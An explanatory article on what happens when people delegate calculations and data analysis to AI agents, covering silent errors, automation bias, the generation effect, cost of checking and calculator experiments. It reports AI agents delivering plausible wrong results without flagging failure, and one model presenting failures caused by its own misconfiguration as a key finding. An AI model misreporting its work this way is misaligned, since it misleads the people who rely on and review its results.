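# Delegating Calculation to AI: Effects on Understanding Data and Finding Errors

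## What it means to delegate a calculation and review the result

To delegate a calculation is to have a tool or an AI system do a calculation or data-handling step that a person would otherwise do. People have delegated arithmetic to calculators and spreadsheets for decades. They now also delegate whole analyses to large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write and run computer code, and to agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own, such as opening files, cleaning tables, running the analysis and writing up the results. The person is left to review the result, which means judging it with or without inspecting the data and steps behind it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describe the change as a shift from doing the work to steering it. Their notion of steering covers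 framing the problem, deciding what to delegate and verifying the results.

People who review an AI's calculation may know less about the data and the method than people who do the calculation themselves. They may also be worse at noticing errors. These are separate worries, because either problem can occur without the other.

### One average, two mistakes

A shop takes eight orders, worth 42, 38, 40, 45, 39, 44, 41 and 39 dollars. They average 41.00. Now suppose the file had one of two errors before anyone computed the average. In the first, the till recorded the 41 in cents, as 4100. In the second, the file also contained two orders with no amount, and the software that prepares the file turned the blanks into zeros.

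| What the file holds | Rows | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight amounts, correct | 8 | 328 | 41.00 |
| The 41 stored as 4100 | 8 | 4,387 | 548.38 |
| The eight amounts and two blanks stored as 0 | 10 | 328 | 32.80 |

A visible error produces a failed check, a crash or an absurd value, such as an average order of 548.38 in a shop where nobody spends more than 45. A silent error, such as the average of 32.80, leaves a plausible result and passes the available checks. The file's total matches the 328 in the till, since zeros add nothing, and its ten rows match the ten orders the shop took. A person going through the rows would notice two orders worth nothing, but someone who reads only the line "average order: 32.80" can't see them.

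Whether a reviewer notices a mistake depends partly on the size of the file and on what the summary includes. If the 4100 were in a file of 8,000 orders that average 41.00, the average would rise only to 41.51, which nobody would question. But a summary that listed the smallest order next to the average would reveal the zeros at once. A large file also reduces the advantage of the person who does the calculation, because nobody reads 8,000 rows. That person would find the zeros only by sorting the column, plotting it or happening to scroll past one.

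The rows alone are also not enough to determine the right answer. 32.80 is correct if the two blanks are cancelled orders and the owner wants to know the takings per order placed, but wrong if the amounts are missing because the card reader failed.

Silent errors make up a large part of at least one AI data agent's failures. *Fail Loudly* (2026) audits DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results, on three sets of data-analysis tasks. Of 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8%) delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. A reviewer who waited for a crash or an error message would have missed them. The percentage covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails.

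### Degrees of delegation

When the shop's owner works out the average with pencil and paper, she has to read every amount to add it. If she types the amounts into a spreadsheet and writes a formula for the average, she still reads each one as she types, and she delegates only the arithmetic. More often, the till exports a file and she writes a formula that covers a whole column, so she delegates the reading as well. If the column runs off the bottom of the screen, she may never see most of it.

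A short program can load the file, remove duplicates, fill the blanks and compute the average without anyone seeing the table. But the programmer has to decide how to handle blanks or accept the software library's default, and that decision is recorded in a line of code that someone can read later. The programmer may see fewer rows than someone using a spreadsheet but understand the steps better.

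When the owner directs an AI step by step, she writes none of this herself. She asks it to load the file, looks at the first rows, asks how many amounts are missing and tells it to leave them out. She still makes the decisions, as long as she knows there are decisions to make. When she delegates the whole calculation, she asks for the average order and accepts a finished analysis, perhaps with a chart and a paragraph of commentary. The AI has decided how to treat the missing amounts, and she may not know there was a decision to make.

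A person who starts by directing an agent step by step can easily end up waiting for its results and accepting them. Current agents make this easier because, as Ma and colleagues point out, their interfaces increasingly let users waive approvals and suppress interruptions.

"Doing it oneself" is therefore a matter of degree, so when reading an experiment, it matters what AI is compared with. People who switch to AI from pencil arithmetic lose much more contact with the data than people who switch from a spreadsheet formula. Most working analysts would otherwise use a formula or a script, and they already left most rows unread with those, so they may have given up some of what people fear losing to AI years ago.

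It also matters which step a person delegates. An owner who works out the average by hand, from a printed list that leaves out every zero, gets 41.00. If she uses a formula on a file that other software has already cleaned, she has in some sense done the calculation herself, but she still gets 32.80 because the cleaning introduced the error.

### Knowing the data, knowing the method, catching the error

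Data familiarity is knowing what the rows of a dataset represent, which values are typical, and where the gaps and oddities are. Method understanding is being able to explain how the analysis produced a result and why it used those steps. A cashier who knows that the card reader fails on Saturdays has data familiarity but may have no idea how the software calculated 32.80. A statistician who reads the code and sees that it sets blanks to zero has method understanding but may not know what a blank means in this shop. Either of them could catch the mistake, but both might well miss it.

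Analysts who check AI work use both the procedure and the data, but they differ in which they put first. In the study *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), participants had to confirm or reject an AI's analysis. Some focused on what the AI had done and used the data to help them follow the procedure. Others focused on whether the data made sense and treated the procedure as background. Participants also switched between the two. One read the code alongside the data, noticed a problem in the code, and then checked the result data alone to confirm it. These categories describe what participants were trying to find out, so they don't establish that participants had two separate kinds of knowledge. Still, a reviewer who can check only the procedure or only the data has fewer ways to find an error.

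Some errors are nearly impossible to find by examining only the data or only the calculation. The zeros are a fault in the data, but *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes silent failures in which every row may be correct and the computation answers the wrong question. A database query runs without errors but groups the records by the wrong field, a compliance report counts all transactions instead of those in one jurisdiction, or a clinical analysis selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. Someone who knows the patient table well could still miss that last error without looking at the query. Reading the AI's account of its steps may not help either. In another of the paper's examples, the AI's explanation is that it left out trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them, so a reviewer who relied on the explanation would describe the wrong method.

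Catch rate is the share of the errors present that reviewers notice. If ten reports contain four errors between them and a reviewer notices three, the catch rate is 75%. A good experiment also counts false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything has a catch rate of 100% without distinguishing errors from correct work. An overall catch rate can also mislead when it combines different kinds of error. Suppose reviewers notice all of ten visible errors and two of ten silent ones. Their overall catch rate is 60%, even though they missed eight of the ten errors most likely to reach a customer.

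None of these three measures can stand in for another. People remember material they produced better than material they read, a finding called the generation effect. This suggests that delegating a calculation makes people somewhat less familiar with the data, but someone can remember a row without noticing that it is wrong. Finished work is also a poor proxy for validity or understanding. Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals build a model of employee attrition with an AI agent, and scored how complete the work was separately from whether it was valid and how well people understood it.

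Even if delegation clearly lowered the catch rate, results might not be worse, because the number of uncaught errors also depends on how many are made. Suppose an analyst working alone makes 10 serious errors in 100 analyses and catches 7, leaving 3. If an AI makes 4 in 100 and the analyst, now reviewing, catches 1, there are still 3 left. The catch rate has fallen from 70% to 25%, but customers are no worse off. If the AI makes only 2 errors in 100, they are better off even when the reviewer catches none. This is the best argument for not worrying much about lost skill, but it depends entirely on the AI's error rate, which is hard for the reviewer to know if the errors are silent.

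### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance occurs when someone accepts a particular AI output that is wrong. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking or weighing other evidence.

The owner shows automation bias if she has the list of orders open beside the summary but does not look at it because the software has already given her a number. If she has only the summary, she may accept 32.80 because she has no other evidence. She has over-relied on the software in both cases, but the remedies differ. A warning to be vigilant might help in the first case but can do little in the second, where she needs access to the list of orders.

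The bias can also persist for years without doing harm, as long as the aid is right. An experiment that gives people only correct AI output cannot detect over-reliance, because careful and careless reviewers both accept correct answers. Researchers have to plant errors or find real ones. They also have to count how often people reject correct output, since a person who rejects everything never over-relies but gets no benefit from the tool.

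Asking people how much they trust AI does not reliably show how much they rely on it. Ma and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and cite earlier findings that the two can diverge. A person may think an agent highly accurate and still keep a task because the stakes are high. It seems at least as likely that a person near a deadline will delegate a task to an agent they doubt.

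### How good AI analysis is in late 2026

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong. The best models are very capable. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a capabilities index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the index, with a score of 174.

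In November, Epoch also tested six models on real tasks from its own work, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

In an October round on slightly older models, each model received 11 tasks in five areas, with about the context that a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no human help. The round therefore tested full delegation, where a person receives finished work, and is weak evidence of how the same models do when a competent analyst directs them. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data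 analysis than on open-ended work. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. So a record of no passes is partly due to the choice of tasks, which left out some work that AI already does well enough.

The errors that remain may be the kind that reviewers find hardest to catch. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that its weak spots are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (fluent false statements), which makes them harder to describe. That is one practised user's impression, but a case from Epoch's October test fits it well. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer.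 Hong and colleagues report that it then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The shop's blanks became zeros in much the same way. A reader of the write-up would have found a plausible result about weak models, but anyone who opened a few of the empty runs would have had a good chance of spotting the limit.

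## Why doing a calculation might teach more than checking one

A reviewer can open a few empty runs or scroll through the orders at any time, but has to think of it first. Someone who worked through the rows has already seen them. Psychologists have good reasons to expect that doing a calculation teaches people things that reading the result does not, and also to expect the opposite for some people and some tasks. Most of the evidence comes from word lists, multiplication problems and algebra lessons, so it can show how learning works but not how much an analyst loses by delegating to an AI.

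### Remembering what you worked out

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had some students read pairs of words on cards, such as "rapid, fast". Other students saw only "rapid" and the letter f, and had to come up with "fast" from the rule that the two words were synonyms. Both groups said the words aloud, so the main difference was whether they read the second word or produced it themselves. In all five experiments, students remembered the words better when they had produced them, which Slamecka and Graf called the generation effect.

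Researchers have since run hundreds of such comparisons. Across 126 articles, people remember about 10 percentage points more of what they produce than of what they read. Larger studies find smaller effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished, but correcting for this still leaves an advantage of about 8 points. The advantage is about twice as large when the same people produce some items and read others (14 points) as when separate groups do each (7 points). The smaller figure is probably the better guide for an analyst who delegates a whole analysis, since she has no calculations of her own to favour over the AI's.

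The benefit is larger for numbers than for words, about 21 points against 13, which suggests that the theory applies well to arithmetic. But the benefit is smaller in studies with lists of more than 50 items than in those with 25 or fewer. The shop's eight orders are well within the range of these experiments, while a file of 8,000 is far outside it.

Nobody needs to remember the average, though, because it is on the page. Being familiar with data mostly means knowing the inputs, and the evidence that calculating helps people remember those is mixed. In one of Slamecka and Graf's experiments with rhyming pairs, students were better at recognising the word they had produced but no better at recognising the word on the card. If calculation worked the same way, the owner would remember her 41.00 and not the orders behind it. Multiplication seems to be different. In *A procedural explanation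 of the generation effect*, people who worked out the products also remembered the numbers they had multiplied better, whether the problems were simple or difficult. The kind of test may explain some of the difference, since Slamecka and Graf found that only the produced words benefited in recognition tests, but that the benefit was not limited in this way when one word served as a cue for the other.

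*Cognitive Operations and the Generation Effect* (Crutcher and Healy, 1989) separated the effect of doing arithmetic from that of seeing the answer. Participants saw simple multiplication problems, some with the answer printed, and either multiplied for themselves or left it to the experimenter or a calculator. They remembered the answers better when they had done the multiplication, even in tests up to a week later, and having the answer printed made no overall difference. So a reviewer who recalculates a result may learn about as much as the person who first calculated it, and more than a reviewer who only reads it.

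That finding did not hold for bookkeeping. Mason, Healy and Marmie (1998), in *The Effects on Recall and Recognition of Simple and Complex Numbers*, gave 53 accounting students small balance sheets in which two kinds of assets added up to a total. The students copied every problem. For some problems they also checked the total, and for others one of the two figures that went into it. Checking the total did not help them remember it any better than copying did, and a second experiment with 60 psychology students had the same result.

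Mason and colleagues reasonably call this result inconclusive. Copying a sum by hand for 15 seconds, knowing that a memory test is coming, takes far more attention than glancing at an AI's summary. And when the figures were as untidy as 11,635, the accounting students could recall the first two digits of only about one total in ten, which left little room for a difference to appear. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that people always remember what they check. It also can't show whether checking helps people notice errors, because every total was correct.

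People who check a calculation may be able to learn as much as those who do it if they change how they read. In *Processing strategies and the generation effect*, participants first found that they remembered items they had generated better than items they had read. They then read later material differently, and the advantage of generating disappeared. Delegating a calculation may therefore reduce learning partly because reviewers read passively, which they can change. It is much less clear that anyone would keep reading actively through a hundred routine reports.

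Practice also teaches people little when they already have the skill. McNamara and Healy (1998), in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, had 64 students practise easy problems such as 40 × 9 and harder ones such as 14 × 9. Half worked out the answers and half typed in answers they could see. Afterwards, those who had worked out the answers were more accurate than the others only on the harder problems. An analyst who has computed thousands of averages will learn almost nothing about averaging from one more, though she could still learn something about this particular set of orders.

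### What people lose when they hand work over

Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) groups such habits together. Cognitive offloading is the use of physical action to reduce the mental work of a task, such as tilting your head to read a rotated picture, setting a reminder on a phone, or leaving a sum to a calculator. Their summary, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, adds that people decide what to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and that these judgements can be mistaken. Someone might therefore delegate a step she does well and keep one she does badly.

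People who keep information outside their heads may not notice when it changes. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), 72 students listened to lists of about 20 words and typed them into a computer file. After each list, they counted backwards by sevens for half a minute with the screen off, then used the file to write down what they had heard. During the last of these breaks, the experimenter secretly added a word to the file, and every student wrote it down.

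Students were, on average, 89% confident in the words they had really heard. Their confidence in the extra word was 79% when it was in the middle of the list. When it was at the top, where people usually remember more, their confidence was 46%, which means many students wrote the word down despite having doubts.

These students had typed in every genuine word themselves a minute earlier. An owner who types in her own orders runs the same risk if other software later changes the file. But Risko and colleagues let every student use a file, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who relied on memory alone would have done better. The students also had no reason to suspect the file, which had been right on all the earlier lists.

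Offloading arithmetic or memory can leave people with more attention for other things. In three experiments, people remembered more of a second list of words when they had saved the first list to a folder than when they had deleted it. Saving helped only if they believed it was reliable. Similarly, an analyst may have to trust an AI with the arithmetic before she can stop thinking about it, and that trust would also give her less reason to look for mistakes.

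All of these experiments lasted hours or days, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what happens over a career. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes industrial plants where designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes skill, which fades without use, and knowledge of what the plant is doing at that moment, which operators build up by controlling it. Operators therefore have to deal with the hardest cases after losing the practice that the easy ones used to provide. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they gained by running it by hand, but their successors won't.

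An analyst who doubts a result can usually stop, open the file and get to know the data then, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes. The loss of up-to-date knowledge, which later "out-of-the-loop" experiments looked for, is therefore less serious for analysts than for the operators in Bainbridge's plants. Her point about successors still applies fully. A senior analyst who delegates today can draw on years of cleaning tables by hand, so a study of such analysts could find no harm even if delegation will leave the next generation unable to review results.

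People may also not realise what they have lost. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive psychologist Molly Crockett argued this about science in a 2024 *Nature* paper, and explained it in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. They worry that scientists who use AI will produce more while understanding less. One role they describe for AI is the "Quant", which processes more data than people can handle.

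Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions. People with an illusion of explanatory depth think they understand something because someone around them does, or because they can look it up. People with an illusion of exploratory breadth think they are considering every possible question when they are considering only those that AI is good at answering. People with an illusion of objectivity think that an AI has no standpoint, or that it represents every standpoint.

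The illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do, matters most for review. An owner who reads a fluent paragraph about her average order may feel that she knows how her customers spend and see no reason to open the file. Messeri and Crockett support this by analogy with research in which people mistook access to a search engine for their own knowledge. They give a reason to measure understanding with test questions instead of asking people how well they understand, but they did not measure how much understanding scientists lose.

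### When studying a solution teaches more

The best-established argument on the other side comes from research on teaching. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who solved every practice problem with students who studied some of the problems with the solutions written out. The second group learned faster and made fewer errors on similar problems. The usual explanation for this worked-example effect is that beginners who try to solve a problem use most of their limited attention looking for the next step, and have little left for noticing why the right step works.

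The advantage of studying solutions shrinks as people learn, and it can reverse. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that trainees with more experience eventually did better by solving problems than by studying solutions, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. People who already know a procedure still have to read a full explanation and reconcile it with what they know. This suggests that beginners may learn more about a method by studying an AI's analysis than by struggling through their own, while people with some training may learn more by doing the analysis themselves.

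But an AI's finished analysis is often a poor worked example. A teacher's example is correct and shows each step, and the student's only task is to learn from it. The shop's summary is a single line that shows no steps and is wrong. A beginner who studies an AI's code might learn a great deal about averages but also wrongly learn that blanks count as zero, because beginners are the least able to spot such errors. So research on worked examples supports delegation only when the AI shows its steps, the steps are right and the person studies them.

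Worked examples teach procedures, which is method understanding, while the card and multiplication experiments mostly measure memory for particular items, which is closer to data familiarity. Both findings can therefore be true of the same person. The owner might learn how to compute a trimmed average from the AI's code without learning that two of her orders were blank.

People who expect harm should therefore predict that someone who delegates will know less about the data's typical values, gaps and odd rows, especially if she would otherwise have added up the figures by hand. People who expect delegation to help by freeing attention should predict that she will know the data at least as well, but only if she spends the time she saves on it. If the owner saves ten minutes of adding and uses five of them to plot her orders, she'll probably know them better than if she had added them up,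 but not if she just goes home ten minutes early. An experiment can find either result, depending on whether it gives both groups the same amount of time or lets people stop when they have an answer.

### Verified and understood

Even if AI made hardly any errors, it might still matter whether anyone understood its results. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and ask what people should still do. They published it in October, the same month OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

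Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is one that someone has checked by methods the scientific community accepts, such as repeating the study or running a proof checker. An understood finding is a verified one that people in the community can also explain, defend and contest. A mathematician can go through a machine's proof line by line and learn that a theorem is true without learning why. Similarly, if an AI carried out a study and the study passes a check, the result is verified but not yet understood.

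Scientists have long delegated calculation, and few could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni argue that delegating to AI is different. When individuals stopped doing a task in the past, they say, the knowledge usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, who could still answer questions about it. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI can do both the work and the checking.

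This answer is convincing for a long analysis that nobody has followed, but much weaker for a single average, since millions of people know how averages work. Heidari and Mohseni's standard also applies to a whole community, so an individual can delegate a great deal as long as somebody else still understands the method. But there may be nobody else who understands the data. For example, perhaps only one cashier knows what a blank means in this shop's data.

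The distinction also shows how little some checks achieve. If the owner asks a second program for the average and it also treats blanks as zeros, it will return 32.80 again. Heidari and Mohseni accept that repeating a result shows that it is robust, not that it is true. To challenge 32.80, someone has to know that no order in the file should be worth zero.

They would let researchers use AI extensively to check work that the researchers understand. They want newcomers to carry out analyses and fix errors without AI until they are competent, which is close to a remedy for the problem Bainbridge raised about successors. These positions follow from their view of what science is for. Someone who wants only correct answers, and has another way to verify them, could reject that view without being wrong about the evidence.

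### Three steps to catching an error

Understanding a result well enough to contest it does no good if nobody looks. To catch a silent error, a reviewer has to check the result at all, look at evidence that bears on the error, and recognise the error when she sees it. The catch rate is the product of the three chances:

catch rate = chance of checking × chance of looking at relevant evidence, given a check × chance of recognising the error, given that evidence

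Suppose reviewers have a 0.6 chance of checking a result, a 0.5 chance of then looking in the right place, and a 0.7 chance of then recognising the error. Out of 100 silent errors, they would check 60 of the results, look in the right place for 30 and recognise 21. The catch rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21, so reviewers would miss nearly four errors in five even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

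Doing the calculation can affect every step of finding an error. An owner who adds up a printed list has to look at each amount, so if the list includes the two zeros, her first two chances are both 1 and she can miss the error only by failing to recognize it. With the same 0.7 chance of recognition, she would catch it 70% of the time. She loses most of that advantage if she uses a formula for the whole column. Knowing the data mainly helps with recognition, because an order worth 0 looks wrong to someone who knows what orders are usually worth, while understanding the method mainly helps a reviewer decide where to look.

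A reviewer who has only the summary can't look at the right evidence, so the catch rate is 0 no matter how often they check or how well they recognize errors. When all three chances are above 0, raising the lowest one to 100% increases the catch rate most. In the example, the catch rate would rise from 21% to 35% if everyone checked, to 30% if recognition were perfect, and to 42% if everyone who checked looked at the right evidence.

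Multiplying the three numbers is risky if they come from different experiments. Suppose the relevant evidence is always on the screen, and half of all reviewers are diligent experts who always check and always recognise the error, while the other half never do either. One experiment would find that 50% of people check. Another, which put the evidence in front of everyone, would find that 50% recognise the error. Multiplying these gives 25%, but the true catch rate is 50%, because the people who check are the same people who recognise errors. If the experts were instead too confident to check, and the others did the checking, multiplying would overestimate the catch rate. The formula holds only if the chance of recognition is measured among people who chose to check and found the evidence.

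### When a check is worth its cost

A low chance of checking may look like laziness, but checking takes time, and sometimes the time is worth more than the errors it would prevent. A check pays for itself when

error rate × catch rate × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

In a hypothetical example, a check costs 40 dollars and catches half of the errors, and an uncaught error costs 2,000 dollars. The calculation assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, and it ignores false alarms.

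| Error rate of the AI | Loss a check prevents, on average | Worth checking? | Wrong results that go out | Expected cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Yes | 5% | 140 |
| 5% | 50 | Yes | 2.5% | 90 |
| 3% | 30 | No | 3% | 60 |
| 2% | 20 | No | 2% | 40 |

At an error rate of 5%, a check costs 40 dollars and prevents 50 dollars of loss, so the analyst should check. She catches half of the errors, so 2.5% of results still go out wrong. The expected cost is 90 dollars, of which 40 is for the check and 50 for the errors she misses. If the AI's error rate falls to 3%, a check prevents only 30 dollars of loss, so she should stop checking. Then 3% of results go out wrong, and more customers receive a wrong result than before, even though the AI makes fewer errors.

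Yet the expected cost has fallen from 90 dollars to 60, and it would have been 70 if she had kept checking. So people who check less as AI improves aren't necessarily making a mistake, even if more errors go uncaught. With these figures, skipping the check costs less once the error rate falls below 4%. A cheaper check would lower that threshold, which is why Vasconcelos and colleagues studied whether people rely less on wrong AI answers when verification is easier.

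The sum can mislead an analyst who doesn't bear the loss herself. If an uncaught error costs her customers 2,000 dollars but her only 200, a check at the 5% error rate is worth 5 dollars to her and 50 to everyone together. She'll skip the check because, on her own figures, it isn't worth doing.

It also treats the catch rate as fixed, which Bainbridge would dispute. Suppose the analyst stops checking when the AI's error rate is 3%, and after some years without practice, her catch rate drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Then she gets unfamiliar data on which the AI is wrong 6% of the time. With her old skill, a check would have prevented 60 dollars of loss, and the expected cost would have been 100 dollars per result. Now a check would prevent only 36 dollars of loss, so she doesn't check, and the expected cost is 120 dollars. The lost skill costs her 20 dollars on each difficult result, while she saved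 10 dollars on each ordinary one. By this arithmetic, she still comes out ahead unless more than a third of her results are difficult. A much larger loss per error would change that answer.

Once she stops checking, she also has little way to find out the AI's error rate. She could keep track by checking one result in 20, at an average cost of 2 dollars per result. But a small sample provides little information about rare errors, especially if she misses half of them. Out of 1,000 results she would check 50, and she would expect to find 1.25 errors at an error rate of 5% and 0.75 at 3%. If she found one error, she couldn't tell whether the AI was accurate enough to leave unchecked.

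## Experiments with calculators, spreadsheets and automated monitors

Researchers who plant errors can count how many go unnoticed, which an analyst spot-checking an AI's work can't do. They have run such experiments with calculators, spreadsheets and flight simulators since at least the 1990s. The results are good evidence of how people behave when a tool that has been right so far gives a wrong answer, but they don't show how often current AI is wrong.

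### A calculator that gives wrong answers

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) had 482 American students solve maths problems on a computer with an on-screen calculator. For 362 of them, the calculator gave wrong answers to some problems. The students believed they were helping to test a tutoring program. They could ignore the calculator, but nearly all used it.

In an opening experiment with 240 students, half used a working calculator and half used one that added 15% to the correct answer on two of the six problems. One of these problems asked how old a woman born in 1942 was in 1994. The correct answer was 52, but the calculator showed 60. The other asked for the cost per credit hour if 12 hours cost $6,766. The calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83.

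LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious if she typed the whole sum at least twice, or if she entered the right answer after seeing the wrong one. Students with a working calculator almost never retyped these sums, so retyping is a fair sign of doubt. But the measure is generous, because the calculator repeated its error every time and a student who retyped the sum and then accepted 60 still counted as suspicious.

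Even so, only 21% of the students who used the calculator for the woman's age became suspicious, and only 7% of those who used it for the tuition did. The age is easy to check because four minus two is two, so the answer has to end in 2. Only 4 of the 120 students expressed suspicion of the calculator when a box at the end invited feedback.

The errors may have been too small to notice. In a second experiment, with 120 students, the calculator added 120% instead of 15% and gave two answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. A third experiment, with 122 students, repeated this and offered prizes for good performance.

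| Sum | Correct answer | Calculator showed | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
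| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Half the students saw word problems about a grandmother's age and a tuition bill, while the others saw only the sums. Suspicion rose a great deal when the calculator gave the woman's age as 114. The size of the error can't be the whole explanation, because the tuition answer was wrong by the same proportion and only 15% of students doubted it when no prize was offered. When LaCour and colleagues compared the experiments, they found that the larger error raised suspicion mainly among students with word problems. An age of 114 is absurd, but 114 looks ordinary as the difference between two four-digit numbers. Whether people notice an error therefore depends partly on whether they know what the number stands for. That knowledge doesn't expose every error, since the wording made no detectable difference when the calculator showed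 60, a believable age for a grandmother.

In all three experiments, students who scored higher on a 28-question numeracy test were more likely to become suspicious. They were no less likely to use the calculator. Researchers can't assign numeracy at random, so differences in care or general ability may partly explain the result, but it is what we would expect if people need some idea of the right answer to recognise a wrong one.

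LaCour and colleagues told students that 12 of the top 15% of performers would receive a five-dollar gift card. These students scored 16.6 on the numeracy test, against 14.4 in the earlier experiments, but were not reliably more suspicious of the wrong ages and tuition costs. LaCour and colleagues conclude that lack of motivation doesn't explain why people miss the errors. The prize is weak support for that conclusion because the gift cards totaled only 60 dollars, less than 50 cents a student. Most of the earlier students also attended a different university, so the prize may not explain the higher scores. Suspicion about the tuition costs did rise, from 15% to 30% by the paper's counts (its printed percentage, 38%, doesn't match them).

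These experiments show that many people will accept a wrong answer to a sum they could have checked in seconds. The experiments can't show that delegating the sums made students worse at noticing errors, because no group had to solve the problems by hand. The students who did the subtraction in their heads never saw the 60 and aren't counted in the percentages.

### What a working calculator does for people

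Real calculators almost never get a sum wrong, so in everyday use the number of human mistakes they prevent matters more. Boyle and Farreras (2015), in *The Effect of Calculator Use on College Students' Mathematical Performance*, gave 200 college students ten questions from an old third-grade arithmetic test. They randomly assigned 103 students to use a calculator and 97 to use only pencil and paper. The calculator group averaged 9.40 correct answers and the pencil-and-paper group 8.49, so using a calculator cut the share of wrong answers from 15% to 6%.

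Almost all of the benefit was in the arithmetic. Twenty-two students got 92 × 34 wrong without a calculator, and none did with one. The calculator helped much less when the hard part was deciding what to calculate. In one question, Jane had $2.75 and Mary had $0.95 more than Jane, and students had to find Jane and Mary's total. Eighteen students got this wrong with a calculator, compared with 20 without.

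The same limit appeared when LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², a problem on which their calculator worked correctly. The answer is negative because, by convention, the square comes before the minus sign. Only 7 of the 120 students in the second experiment got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25, got the correct product and did not add the minus sign.

Limited evidence suggests that calculators may make conceptual errors more common. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a literature review, describes three comparisons of nursing students who worked out doses with and without a calculator. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. The other two found no clear difference.

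Boyle and Farreras's figures also show that, even if students had noticed none of the calculator's errors, it would have had to get about one answer in ten wrong before they did as badly as the students with pencil and paper.

A test taken with a calculator can't show what people could do without one. There is more evidence on that from schools. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined the results of 53 studies, and Ellington published an analysis of 54 in 2003. Pupils did better at both calculation and problem-solving when they could use calculators in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that using calculators in class had held them back. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's earlier analysis of 79 studies found gains in basic skills in every grade except the fourth.

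These studies are reassuring about using calculators as part of teaching, which is different from handing over the work. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* also reports that calculators can improve pupils' skills, but only with thoughtful use. The review recommends that primary schools use them regularly but not every day, and suggests that pupils learn to estimate a tricky answer before working it out on the calculator. Those pupils then have an estimate to check the calculator's answer against, which someone who asks an AI for an average usually lacks.

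LaCour and colleagues point to newer studies in which people who use calculators more have weaker maths skills. These are correlations, and weaker skills could be what leads people to use calculators more. In the prize experiment, students who took longer over the numeracy questions were more likely to use the calculator.

The effect of replacing practice with a calculator seems to depend on what people already know. Vanderbilt University (2008) describes an experiment in which third graders spent a class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers, others read them from a calculator, and then all took a test. Pupils who already knew some multiplication facts did equally well either way, but those who were weak at multiplying did worse after reading the answers. This fits McNamara and Healy's finding that working out answers helped adults only on the harder problems.

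To rule out prior knowledge, Aryn Pyke and Jo-Anne LeFevre (2011) invented an arithmetic in which A + 2 = C, because C comes two letters after A. They compared people who worked out the answers with people who used a calculator. In one version, people had two seconds to try to remember the answer, too little time to count it out, before the calculator appeared. Pyke and LeFevre concluded that using a calculator doesn't necessarily stop people from learning to recall the answers directly. A likely reason is that people remember something better later if they try to recall it while studying, which Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre (2018) describe as the testing effect in *Expediting arithmetic automaticity*. So some of the learning people lose by delegating may come from skipping this attempt, which takes only seconds, rather than from skipping the calculation. However, the finding concerns short facts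 that people see repeatedly, and it may not apply to datasets, which people rarely see as often.

### How many errors people find in spreadsheets

It would be unfair to expect people who review AI work to catch every error, since people miss errors in human work too. Experiments on spreadsheets have measured how many they miss.

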